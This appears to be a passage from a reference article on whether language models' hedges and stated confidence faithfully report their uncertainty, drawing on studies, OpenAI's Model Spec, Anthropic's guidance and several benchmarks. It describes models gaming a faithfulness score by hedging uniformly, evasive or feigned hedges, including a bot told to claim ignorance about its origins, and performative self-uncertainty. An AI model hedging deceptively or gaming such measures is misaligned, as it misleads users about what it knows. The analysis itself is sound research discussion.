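Averaging the score over many answers can overrate a model that never hedges. If the model states everything firmly, its average faithfulness equals its average confidence, which might be 0.9 on an easy quiz. Yona and colleagues therefore sorted answers into ten bins by confidence and gave each bin equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5, which they used as the baseline.

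However, a model can beat that baseline even if its hedges don't depend on its confidence. If it attached the same hedge to everything, and readers took the hedge as 50%, the gap would average 0.25 across the bins and the score would be 0.75. Saying "60% sure" on every answer has the same weakness. A score below 0.75 therefore doesn't prove that a model hedges faithfully, and anyone who reports one should also show whether decisiveness rises with confidence.

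None of the five Gemini and GPT models tested in 2024 reached 0.75 on questions that included many about obscure people and works. With no instruction about uncertainty, they scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they never hedged, even when their answers to the same question conflicted. Telling the models to hedge when unsure raised Gemini Ultra's score to 0.70 on one set of questions. Adding worked examples to that instruction lowered it to 0.53 but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 0.58 to 0.63. Every other score was below 0.60. Even in the best cases, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence.

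*MetaFaith* (2025) later found the same failure in a wider range of models, though prompts that told a model to attend to its own uncertainty improved faithfulness by up to 61%. A model could raise its score by 50%, from 0.5 to 0.75, just by hedging every answer equally, and Liu and Cohan found that a prompt of this kind made a model's hedges less distinct from one another. In May 2026, Yona and colleagues still judged that language models were poor at conveying their uncertainty faithfully.

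Models that reason at length before answering need a different procedure, because two attempts at the same problem may have no matching steps to compare. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) kept the reasoning up to a given step, let the model continue from there ten times, and counted how many continuations agreed with the original step. By this measure, DeepSeek-R1-8B averaged 0.66 and QwQ-32B 0.67. These scores cover only the range of confidence each model showed, so they are not comparable with the 2024 scores. A comparison of models before and after reasoning training showed that the training alone had not made them more faithful.

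### Four cases that separate faithfulness from calibration

Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, and a reader takes a plain answer as certain and the hedged answer below as having a 50% chance of being right.

| Case | Replies naming 1857, out of 20 | Answer given | True year | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, firm and right | 20 | "In 1857." | 1857 | 1.0 |
| Stable, firm and wrong | 20 | "In 1857." | 1859 | 1.0 |
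| Unstable but firm | 8 | "In 1857." | either | 0.4 |
| Stable but hedged | 20 | "Possibly in 1857, but it's hard to say." | either | 0.5 |

The true year has no effect on the score. When a model consistently gives the same wrong answer and states it firmly, Yona and colleagues call the error an honest mistake, and they say that only more knowledge can remove it. Calibration does count such errors. If a model states all its stable answers as certain and a quarter of them are wrong, those answers are perfectly faithful but overconfident by 25 percentage points.

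In the third case, the model is overconfident even if the bridge did open in 1857. The user would have gotten the right year by luck, and the next person to ask would probably get a different one, stated just as firmly.

In the fourth case, the model would give the same answer every time, but its wording makes it sound unsure. This is the part of evasive hedging that an experimenter can measure. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Possibly in 1981" when asked when Britney Spears was born.

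A hedge on a stable answer can still be useful. A model might always give the same year for a minor bridge, but have learned from training that it is right about such bridges only half the time. "Possibly" would then be good calibration, even though it scores 0.5 for faithfulness. To distinguish this from evasion, an experimenter can compare the accuracy of hedged and unhedged stable answers. If both groups are right equally often, the hedge gives the user no information about instability or the risk of error.

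The two goals can therefore conflict, which is why Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) rewarded both at once during training in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*.

There is some evidence that hedges on stable answers are common. Liu and Cohan compared how confident each hedge sounds to people with the model's average confidence when using it. The gap tended to be largest for hedges used with high average confidence. At 90% confidence, words can overstate the model's confidence by at most 10 points, so a large gap there means the words were too weak. Liu and Cohan suggest that models may use these hedges automatically, whatever their confidence, and that hedges used with low confidence are more genuine.

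### Hedges that nobody asked for

Most of these experiments told the models to express uncertainty, which ordinary users seldom do. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) examined what models do without that instruction. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any replies. They then gave 142 factual questions to five models with public weights: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super.

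Each question came in a complete form and in a form with its subject removed. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The best reply to the incomplete version is to ask who is meant. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 52% of the guesses were wrong, compared with 39% of the answers to complete questions.

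Over both forms, hedges appeared on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, so they contained some information. A hedged answer was wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an unhedged one. But the AUROC was only 0.56. The published rates imply that a user who checked every hedged answer would check about 17% of all answers and find about 25% of the errors, compared with 17% if they checked the same number at random.

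The guesses were hard to recognize. The model hedged 27% of its wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of its wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be chance. It mentioned that something was missing, or said whom it assumed the user meant, in only 27 of its 471 attempts at incomplete questions. A few extra words, as in "If you mean Geronimo, Apache," would have let the user catch a wrong assumption at once.

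This study compares hedges with the truth, not with the models' own confidence. The service that ran the models returned no token probabilities, and the researchers did not run their planned test of asking each question repeatedly. The study therefore can't show how many of the unhedged errors were honest mistakes and how many were overconfident guesses.

The labels also have problems. The two raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and Sadi and colleagues later relabelled 247 replies with help from an AI system. The raters' agreement on hedging was also poor at first, and they had to score it again. They put "likely" in the same middle category as a plain statement rather than counting it as a hedge, so the 75.3% includes some answers that a reader would take as slightly doubtful. Fourteen questions referred to answer options that the models were not given.

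The settings may also have reduced hedging, because the models were told to answer concisely and those with adjustable reasoning ran at the lowest level. None of the five was a leading commercial model. The weak link between hedges and errors agrees with the near-chance figures that Tao and colleagues found for most models without instructions, but the exact percentages should not be applied to other assistants.

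### Answers that change from day to day

Users rarely ask a question 20 times, so they don't see whether an answer is stable. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested this for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026. Its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and assessed the replies to 22 of them, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One criterion was whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways. Another was whether it communicated uncertainty and acknowledged its limitations.

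Many answers were accurate throughout, but Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Someone who asked on only one day would have had no sign of the problem unless the chatbot hedged.

Asking a question daily is a less controlled test than the 20 replies in the faithfulness score, because over ten weeks a company may update its model, a search tool may find different pages, and the facts themselves may change. An answer should change if the law does. A test of stability would also miss some of the more frequent faults Full Fact reports. For example, several chatbots gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. A chatbot that did this every day would score perfectly on faithfulness while misinforming a user in Scotland. That user needed to hear that the rule depends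 on which nation they live in, which a model can say with complete confidence.

### Is a repeated answer a belief?

The score measures a model's confidence by how often it repeats an answer. This is open to doubt, because repetition depends partly on temperature, a setting the experimenter can adjust to control how much chance enters into the choice of each token. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 60% and 40% to two one-token answers. At a temperature of 1, it picks the more likely answer 60% of the time. At 0.5 it picks that answer 69% of the time, and at 0 it always does. The model's knowledge is the same in all three cases, but the measured confidence rises from 0.6 to 1.

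Other ways of measuring a model's internal confidence disagree, so they do not settle whether its wording matches that confidence. Gani and colleagues applied three to the same reasoning. On competition mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-8B's wording had an average decisiveness of 0.83. The model's confidence was 0.73 when measured by resampling and 0.76 by a method that also uses its internal activations, so by these measures the wording was too bold. A third method, based on token probabilities, gave 0.91, which would make the wording too cautious. The disagreement is partly due to scale. The third method produces a number with no fixed upper limit, which the researchers divided by 8 and capped at 1, and a larger divisor would have lowered the result.

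Resampling also seems to work better for some questions than others. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) drew repeated answers from Llama 3.1 8B and tried to predict from their agreement which answers were right. This worked on easy questions with short answers, but the predictions were close to chance on a collection of hard problems, and drawing more samples did not help. The faithfulness score is therefore more reliable for questions about facts such as birth years than for questions that need long chains of reasoning.

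Yona and colleagues define expressions of confidence without referring to belief. In their definition, "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" should mean that it might well give a conflicting one. They argue that a model can be honest in this sense even if it can't tell which of its answers are true, because it only has to report on what is inside itself.

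Users take "I am confident" to mean that the answer is probably true, not that the model would repeat it. The score's definition of decisiveness, the probability a reader gives to the claim being true, depends on that interpretation. The formula therefore subtracts how often the model repeats an answer from how likely a reader thinks the answer is to be true. A small gap helps the user only where answers that the model repeats are usually right.

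That condition can fail badly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, DeepSeek-R1-8B answered 6% correctly. The average decisiveness of its reasoning steps was 0.68, and its average confidence, measured by resampling, was 0.65. Its wording roughly matched its confidence on average, yet nearly all its final answers were wrong. Many of the individual steps may have been sound, and averages can hide mismatches in single answers. Faithfulness therefore can't replace a check against the truth, but it helps locate the fault. If a model's words match its confidence and it is still often wrong, it needs better knowledge or a correction based on past results, and training it to hedge more faithfully won't help.

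### Sensing doubt or imitating it

A model might also score well without using its internal state. Yona and colleagues warn that it could learn a simple rule, such as always hedging when a question contains a rare name. Models tend to give unstable answers about obscure people, so the rule would often put the hedge in the right place. The score can't reveal this because it only measures how well the wording matches the repeated answers.

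In *Pinocchio*, Hayes and colleagues trained a small separate model to estimate from a question and an answer the chance that the answer is right. They trained it on the answers of seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, without access to those models' internal workings. On new questions it reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.61 for the answering models' own stated confidence. Its performance did not depend on hedges. Deleting them from every answer changed its AUROC by less than 0.002, and inserting extra ones lowered it by about 0.02. An assistant that learned the same outward signs could hedge its answers well, but its hedges would not be evidence that its own confidence was low.

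This may not matter to the person reading the answer as long as the signs are reliable, but it matters when they are misleading. Experimenters can use resampling to look for questions where the signs are misleading. They could collect questions about obscure subjects on which the model gives the same answer 20 times out of 20, and questions about famous people on which its answers vary. A model that follows the rare-name rule would hedge on the first kind and answer the second firmly (the fourth and third cases in the table above). A model that draws on its own state would do the reverse.

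A subtler rule might still pass, so a stricter test changes the model but keeps the question the same. Researchers could train a model on an invented opening date for a little-known bridge, using plain statements with no words about confidence, until it always repeats the date. If it still hedged about that bridge exactly as before, its hedge must have come from the question. Yona and colleagues point to several methods with a similar purpose. One inserts a concept into a model's internal activations and checks whether the model can report it. Another tests whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a different model can. If the different model predicts equally well when the first will contradict itself, the first model's hedges are no reason to think it has special access to its own uncertainty.

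## Hedging that does not report uncertainty

A speaker can hedge without being in doubt. People soften criticism to be polite, stay vague on a touchy subject to avoid an argument, and add disclaimers so nobody can blame them later. An assistant's replies can contain all these kinds of hedges, whether or not anything in the model resembles a motive.

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, includes sample replies to users labelled as compliant, as having "minor issues" or as violations. In one example, a user asks for an opinion of a haiku, and the compliant reply includes the words "If I were to suggest anything, it might be to enhance the imagery". The "might" softens the criticism rather than expressing a probability, and the user still gets the suggestion.

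Another user asks, "Should tall people be allowed to play sports?" The rejected reply begins, "This is a complex question with many differing perspectives", although hardly anyone disputes the answer. That opening would be safe for any "should" question.

A user asks whether to buy stock in a company called Acme. In the rejected reply, the assistant says that it is not a licensed adviser and that the choice depends on the user's goals, timeline and risk tolerance. This protects the assistant from blame but gives the user no advice.

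An assistant may also hedge because it was instructed to. For example, a business might build a chatbot called Fred on GPT-4 and tell it to claim ignorance if anyone asks whether it is built on GPT-4. OpenAI approves the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred", though it warns that a business that misleads people this way may be breaking its usage policies. The instruction contains the answer, so "I'm not sure" doesn't reflect any uncertainty. OpenAI also permits feigned ignorance to protect instructions explicitly marked as confidential. It expects such cases to be very rare, but they mean that a user can't assume every "I'm not sure" is sincere.

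Of these hedges, only the one about the haiku leaves the user with everything the assistant had to offer. The others are evasive.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI tells its models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. The greater the doubt and the more costly a mistake, the more explicit the model should be. The table shows how OpenAI applies this to some of its examples. (An MD5 hash is a 32-character code that a program calculates from a text. A language model may have memorized a famous one but can rarely produce a new one unaided.)

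| Question | Replies OpenAI accepts | Replies OpenAI rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Why does Acme want to buy XYZ? | Reported and possible reasons, with a note that neither company has confirmed them | One reason stated as fact; "it's hard to say" |
| How many species of large animal died out in the last ice age? | "over 100"; "100-150" | "127" |
| What is the MD5 hash of "gremlin"? | "I'm not sure", with the name of a tool that can compute it | A wrong hash, with or without "I believe" |
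| Why do I get dizzy when I stand up? | The usual explanation, its common causes, and when to see a doctor | "You have orthostatic hypotension." |

The two rejected replies to the Acme question have opposite faults. One states a report as fact, and the other mentions no reports.

OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order is sensible, but when a model should hedge depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose they are worth 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −2 points. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is 3*p* − 2 for a confident answer and *p* − 0.5 for a hedged one. It does best to answer confidently when *p* is above 75%, hedge between 50% and 75%, and decline below 50%. If a confident wrong answer is worth −1 point instead, the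 ranking stays the same, but hedging never beats both alternatives.

By default, OpenAI wants its models to express doubt in conversational phrases such as "I think" and to give percentages only when asked, though it allows ranges for uncertain quantities. The homeowner could expect "10 to 16 weeks", but she would have to ask for the "90% sure". Since people disagree about what "I think" means and models use it inconsistently, this default gives up some clarity for a more natural tone.

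OpenAI tells its models to avoid needless hedging, such as "there's no one-size-fits-all solution", because it wastes the user's time and can seem condescending. That is mainly an objection to style. Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats deliberately vague answers more seriously, as a breach of honesty. But OpenAI also has a separate honesty rule against deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. A model that knew the kitchen would take 10 to 16 weeks and deliberately answered "it varies" would therefore break both companies' rules.

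OpenAI's instruction against excessive hedging is a guideline, the weakest kind of rule, and the context of a conversation can override it. Only an explicit instruction can override the honesty rule. If a user merely sounds anxious, the assistant might add caveats, but it would not be allowed to hide what it knows.

These passages date from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions in December 2025 and August 2026. The August revision clarified how to handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes also describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that was meant to reduce both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing".

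OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 short test conversations to measure how closely the models follow it, with GPT-5 Thinking grading the replies. It graded 72% of GPT-4o's replies as compliant, compared with 89% of its own and 87% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's. But the test averages fewer than three conversations for each of the 225 clauses it covers, so it is far too coarse to show whether a model hedges in the right places.

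### When withholding a verdict is not evasive

Evidence cannot settle some questions because they depend on values. When asked whether taxes on the wealthy should rise, a model following OpenAI's rules sets out the main arguments on each side without choosing between them. Anthropic has trained Claude towards similar behaviour. One of the character traits published in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reads, in part, "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion".

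A good argument for this restraint is that an assistant with hundreds of millions of users could push all of them in the same direction, whereas a columnist who favours higher taxes is one voice among many. OpenAI describes the aim as assisting humanity, not shaping it. It concedes that the policy is controversial, because the assistant may stay neutral on matters that some people consider plainly wrong. It therefore makes exceptions for fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery, which the assistant should clearly call wrong.

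An honest assistant, however, shouldn't present reticence as doubt. If it says "I'd rather not take a side, but here are the strongest arguments", the user knows what it is doing. "It's hard to know" suggests that it looked for an answer and couldn't find one. OpenAI likewise wants opinions framed as subjective rather than uncertain. But one of its approved replies, to a question about affirmative action, is "I don't have any opinions on that", which would be misleading if the model leaned the same way every time someone pressed it. Anthropic's wording avoids this problem because the assistant only declines to offer an opinion.

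A model can stay neutral on a value question without hedging on the related facts. It can decline to say whether taxes should rise and still estimate how much money a particular tax would raise.

Medical and legal caution often has a similar justification. The assistant can't measure the dizzy user's blood pressure, so it shouldn't give a firm diagnosis. The accepted reply names the likely mechanism, suggests standing up slowly, and recommends seeing a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe.

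Whether a reply with a disclaimer is evasive depends on what else it contains. Both the accepted and the rejected replies about Acme stock decline to give financial advice. Without the disclaimer, the accepted reply still includes the advice that most people do better with broad index funds and an offer to make the case for and against Acme. The rejected reply only lists things that matter in every investment.

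A clarifying question also withholds an answer, at least for the moment. It is worthwhile if the expected harm of a wrong guess (its probability times its severity) is greater than the inconvenience of being asked. OpenAI's examples fit this rule. If a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle, the assistant should ask for the name on the label, because a wrong guess could be dangerous. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, it should answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that there are others. Asking which Rochester the user means counts as a violation, since a wrong guess would waste only a few seconds. A clarifying question is evasive when the user's reply would not change the answer, or when the assistant could have covered every reading in a sentence.

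### Five tests for a hedge

The five tests below are this reference's synthesis, not an established method. Each is meant to detect a different sign that a hedge does not report uncertainty, and each can give the wrong result.

#### 1. Does the hedging fall away on questions the model reliably gets right?

An experimenter can collect questions that a model answers correctly every time and check whether it still hedges. For example, the MD5 hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model may well have memorized it. OpenAI accepts the correct hash on its own but rates a reply with the same hash as having "minor issues" if it begins "If I remember correctly".

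"How many continents are there?" is a harder example. The usual answer is seven, but schools in some countries teach six or five, depending on whether they count Europe and Asia, or the Americas, as one. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026) reports that three small models all hedged heavily on this question when the prompt invited caveats. Although the models could presumably give the usual answer, the hedge may have been a correct report that the answer depends on a convention. A test that accepts only "seven" would penalize it.

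The test can also miss evasion. A model might learn to answer quiz questions firmly but keep hedging on everything else, including practical questions it could answer just as reliably. Hedging on a stable answer is also sometimes good calibration, as with the bridge whose opening date a model always repeats but has reason to distrust. The experimenter therefore needs to ask many kinds of questions and check the answers against the truth.

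#### 2. Does the answer exclude any outcome?

To apply this test, we ask what would make the answer false. Nothing could falsify an answer that only calls the topic "a complex question with many differing perspectives".

When an answer states a probability, the test has to apply to that probability and not to the single outcome. A forecast of 50% heads for a fair coin would seem to fail if judged on one toss, because it excludes neither heads nor tails. But it does exclude other probabilities, and a long run of tosses could show it to be wrong.

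An answer can also avoid the question without hedging. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. The rejected reply contains no hedges and one specific fact, that the founding of the People's Republic of China was declared there in 1949. It never mentions the protests and massacre of 1989, which the user almost certainly wanted to know about. To count as non-evasive, an answer must therefore rule out some possible answers to the question the user asked, and someone has to judge what that question was.

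#### 3. Does the answer name the source of the doubt and what would settle it?

In one of OpenAI's examples, the assistant gets a hard competition problem wrong. Presenting the wrong solution confidently is a violation, and so is replying that the question is too hard. OpenAI counts the wrong answer as only a minor fault if the assistant points out an assumption it isn't sure of, which shows the user which step to check.

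OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, tests the same skill on a larger scale, using 5,000 realistic health conversations. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who practise across 60 countries, and physicians wrote separate marking criteria for each conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) lists "responding under uncertainty" as one of seven themes. This theme covers whether a model expresses doubt appropriately when the case is ambiguous or the medical evidence is weak.

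For part of the benchmark, physicians also agreed on what kind of uncertainty each question involved. Reducible uncertainty comes from missing context or unclear wording, and irreducible uncertainty comes from medicine itself. Some questions involve neither. With these labels, a marking scheme can penalize hedging on questions that involve no uncertainty, as well as firm answers on questions that do involve it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) compares how often physicians disagreed in the three groups.

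| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| At least some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Disagreement was about twice as common when the question left something out, but no more common when medicine had no firm answer. This is probably because physicians know how to talk about a disease with an uncertain course, but fill in missing facts about a patient in different ways. If so, an assistant helps most by naming the missing fact. For example, "It depends on whether you take blood pressure medication" is more useful than "dizziness can have many causes".

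*HealthBench Professional*, by Soskin Hicks, Trofimov, Singhal and colleagues at OpenAI, is a successor to HealthBench. It uses conversations that physicians wrote with ChatGPT for Clinicians, and at least three physicians settled the marking criteria for each conversation. Its three categories are consulting on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Readers can't tell from a category score whether a model lost marks for hedging too much, hedging too little or something else.

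This third test fails if the source of doubt is invented. A model can easily list plausible factors, such as "your age, your diet and your medical history", that have no effect on its answer. Supplying the missing fact and asking again can reveal this. If the homeowner says her cabinets are already in the garage, the range of 10 to 16 weeks should narrow or shift. If the assistant gives the same range, the cabinets were not the reason for its doubt. The third test is also unfair to some honest answers, such as a prediction about a coin toss, which nothing can settle before the coin lands.

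#### 4. Does "give me your best estimate" release a narrower answer?

An assistant that says "it varies" and then, when pressed, says "10 to 16 weeks" could have given the range at once. For some questions, OpenAI expects the assistant to give an estimate without being pressed. For example, if a user asks how many piano tuners there are in Chicago, the assistant should say "probably about 100" and then list the assumptions behind the figure.

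*Demands Are All You Need* shows how much hedging depends on the request. It used 50 factual questions and 50 questions of opinion, such as whether remote work is better than office work. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered three versions of every question once, giving 900 replies. One version invited caveats, one added nothing, and one ended by demanding a straight answer with "no maybes, no qualifiers". GPT-4o-mini then scored the hedging in every reply from 0 (none) to 4 (avoids commitment).

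| Version of the question | Average hedging, factual questions | Average hedging, opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invites caveats | 0.81 | 2.38 |
| Nothing added | 0.07 | 1.59 |
| Demands a straight answer | 0.00 | 0.43 |

The demand removed nearly three quarters of the hedging on opinion questions, although it gave the models no new information about the subject. This doesn't prove that the hedges were empty, because one prompt asked for caveats and another forbade them, so the models may just have been following instructions. The scoring was also rough. A person who checked 100 replies gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini for 67 and came within one point for 92. Nobody checked whether the firmer answers were more accurate, and larger models might respond differently.

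The demand for no qualifiers affected individual replies in two different ways. Asked for the best programming language for beginners, a model recommended Python in all three versions. The demand only removed "often depends on their goals" and a mention of JavaScript, so the user learned nothing new. Asked under the same demand whether it is ethical to eat meat, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that it is not, then added, "You asked for no qualifiers, so I removed them. But that was misleading." The hedge had moved from before the answer to after it, and the demand seems to have produced the verdict.

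A forced estimate may therefore be invented, even if the model gives the same one every time. In OpenAI's example about the hash of "gremlin", the wrong answer is the well-known hash of "hello". A model pressed for the hash might give that answer every time, and its estimates would be consistent but wrong. Where the truth is available, the experimenter should check that the narrower answers are right more often than guesses would be.

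#### 5. Does the hedging follow the sensitivity of the topic instead of the evidence?

If a model's hedges follow the evidence, it will say plainly that childhood vaccines don't cause autism, because that question is settled even though it is sensitive. It will hedge about how long a particular brand of paint lasts outdoors, a dull question that may have no settled answer. If it instead hedges about the vaccines and answers firmly about the paint, its hedging reflects how sensitive the topic is.

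Many sensitive questions are also unsettled. Economists disagree about how a higher minimum wage affects employment, so we can't tell from a hedge on that question whether the model is responding to the politics or to the research. Stakes matter too, because a model should be more careful about the dose of a drug than about watering a plant, even if it is equally sure of both answers. A fair test compares questions with similar stakes and varies the sensitivity and the strength of the evidence separately.

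Anthropic's evaluation of November 2025 looks for a related fault, which is treating one political side more cautiously than the other. It consists of 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. In a typical pair, one prompt asks for help from a Democratic point of view and the other asks for the same help from a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies in three ways:

- Even-handedness compares the two replies for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score.
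- Opposing perspectives measures how far a reply acknowledges counterarguments, through caveats, expressions of doubt or words such as "although".
- Refusals counts the replies that decline to help.

Adding caveats evidently does not make a model even-handed. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Opus 4.1 included opposing perspectives most often, in 46% of replies, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at 35%, Grok 4 at 34% and Llama 4 at 31%. Llama 4 used such caveats nearly as often as Grok 4 but was much less even-handed, and Gemini scored highest for even-handedness without being among the four models that used them most.

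The second measure, which tracks opposing perspectives, does not separate useful counterarguments from evasive ones. According to the documentation of Anthropic's *political-neutrality-eval*, the grader rates each reply from 1, for a clear and confident argument, to 5, for one so hedged that its position is hard to make out. Yet Anthropic takes a higher share of replies with opposing perspectives as a sign that a model considers counterarguments more often. The evaluation can detect a model that hedges for only one party. It would be less likely to detect one that hedged both parties' arguments equally heavily, unless the grader marked those replies down as unhelpful.

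The choice of grader affected the results somewhat, but not enough to overturn them. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual judgements of even-handedness, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. The prompts mostly concern American politics, and each conversation has only one reply. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* measures bias differently but also doesn't treat declining to answer as neutral. It counts declining a political question without a valid reason as a form of bias, along with covering only one of several legitimate views.

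In this fifth test, a few striking replies can't establish that a model hedges more about immigration than about trade. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied common methods in which one model searches for patterns like this in another's behaviour. On average, 40% to 95% of the patterns a method reported were false. Testing each suspected pattern on new prompts, with a threshold that allowed for the number of patterns tried, brought this down to around the target of 10%, but also lost about a third of the true patterns.

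### Claude's uncertainty about itself

Claude's remarks about its own nature are a difficult case for all five tests. *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?*, a post written around the release of Claude Mythos Preview, compares three models' answers when asked whether they are conscious. Claude Opus 4.5 described something that seemed like curiosity, but said "I honestly don't know" about real experience. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro said they did not think they were conscious.

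The post gives two possible explanations for Claude's answer. Claude may express uncertainty because Anthropic rewarded it for doing so during training. Or Anthropic may have explained to Claude why it is uncertain and left Claude free to disagree, and Claude may have come to share the view. Anthropic's constitution supports the second explanation, since in it Anthropic calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain" and invites Claude to question anything in the document.

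Other evidence points to direct training. Kyle Fish, who works on AI model welfare at Anthropic, said in a podcast interview that the company aimed for Claude to express uncertainty that reflects its own, and that such answers are "overwhelmingly shaped by how we decide to train them". For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used influence functions, which estimate which training documents contributed most to a given output. The method often identified material about Claude's character, specifically data about uncertainty over consciousness. Anthropic called the model's attraction to the subject "excessive, and in some cases overly performative", and wrote that it would like to avoid directly training the model to make such assertions.

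The five tests give little help here. The first compares the hedge with the right answer, which nobody knows. "I don't know" excludes a confident yes or no, and Claude can give a reason for doubt: its reports about itself may not reflect what happens inside it. But nobody knows what would settle the matter, and pressing Claude for a verdict could easily produce an invented one. The fifth test is more revealing. According to the post, the same phrases also turn up in unrelated conversations where the doubt doesn't apply, which makes the hedge look like a habit.

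Even so, a trained answer can be correct. Researchers are uncertain whether language models have experiences, so "nobody knows" is a fair summary of the evidence, and a flat denial would claim more than anyone can show. OpenAI likewise tells its models not to make confident claims either way about their own consciousness, and describes this default as a practical choice. But phrasing the answer in the first person is misleading. "I genuinely don't know what I am", Anthropic's own example from Mythos Preview, sounds like the result of introspection, and a user could take it as testimony.

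Researchers could investigate this by training two copies of a model on documents that differ only in how confidently they state that such models lack experience. If each copy expressed the same confidence as its documents, its answer would reflect what it was trained on. Any uncertainty it expressed might still be justified, but it would not be independent evidence about whether the model has experience.

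## What preference tuning does to confidence

Base models, which have only been pretrained, are often well calibrated, while the assistants built from them are often overconfident. The usual explanation is that preference tuning causes this overconfidence. Raters prefer answers that sound confident, and reward models learn that preference from the raters' choices. Training then amplifies it by moving the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

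Some of these steps have much better support than others. The conclusion also combines three claims that could each be true without the others: token probabilities lose their calibration, stated confidence becomes too high, and hedging words disappear.

### What raters prefer

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined four collections of preference data that the open-source project OpenAssistant had used to train a reward model. Raters slightly disfavored hedges, which appeared in 5.02% of the texts they rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. They did not favor emphatic confidence either, since phrases of certainty, such as "I'm certain", appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones.

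The preferences were slight. If the data contain equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, a text with a hedge was chosen about 47% of the time, and one with a phrase of certainty about 48% of the time.

Even this small difference may not reflect a bias against hedging, because hedged answers are often worse. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine chatbots multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of those that expressed certainty. A rater who cared only about accuracy would therefore also reject hedged answers more often. To isolate the effect of the wording, an experimenter would have to show raters the same answer with and without a hedge.

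AI raters may instead favor hedged answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines GPT-4V-rated answers to questions about images. Among pairs of answers similar in length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. The share of answers with at least one hedge differed less, at 60.6% for preferred answers and 55.5% for rejected ones. Many of the extra hedges were forms of "suggest," some of which may describe what a picture implies rather than express doubt.

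### What reward models prefer

OpenAssistant's reward model penalized hedges far more heavily than the raters had. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each with only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Developers usually convert the difference between two scores into a predicted preference with this formula:

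P(raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

By this formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings means raters would prefer the plain one 99.7% of the time. An opening without an answer is an unusual thing to score, so the figure may exaggerate the bias in real use. It still suggests that a reward model can turn a slight preference into a very strong one.

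Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested numbers instead of words. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set that marks one answer in each pair as the better, and added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10. They then attached random confidence scores to the answers, between 7 and 10 for high confidence and between 0 and 3 for low, and compared the reward models' choices in four cases:

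- With no scores attached, the models usually picked the better answer.
- With a low score on the better answer and a high score on the worse one, they picked the worse answer much more often.
- Between two copies of the better answer, they preferred the copy with the high score.
- Between two copies of the worse answer, they again preferred the copy with the high score.

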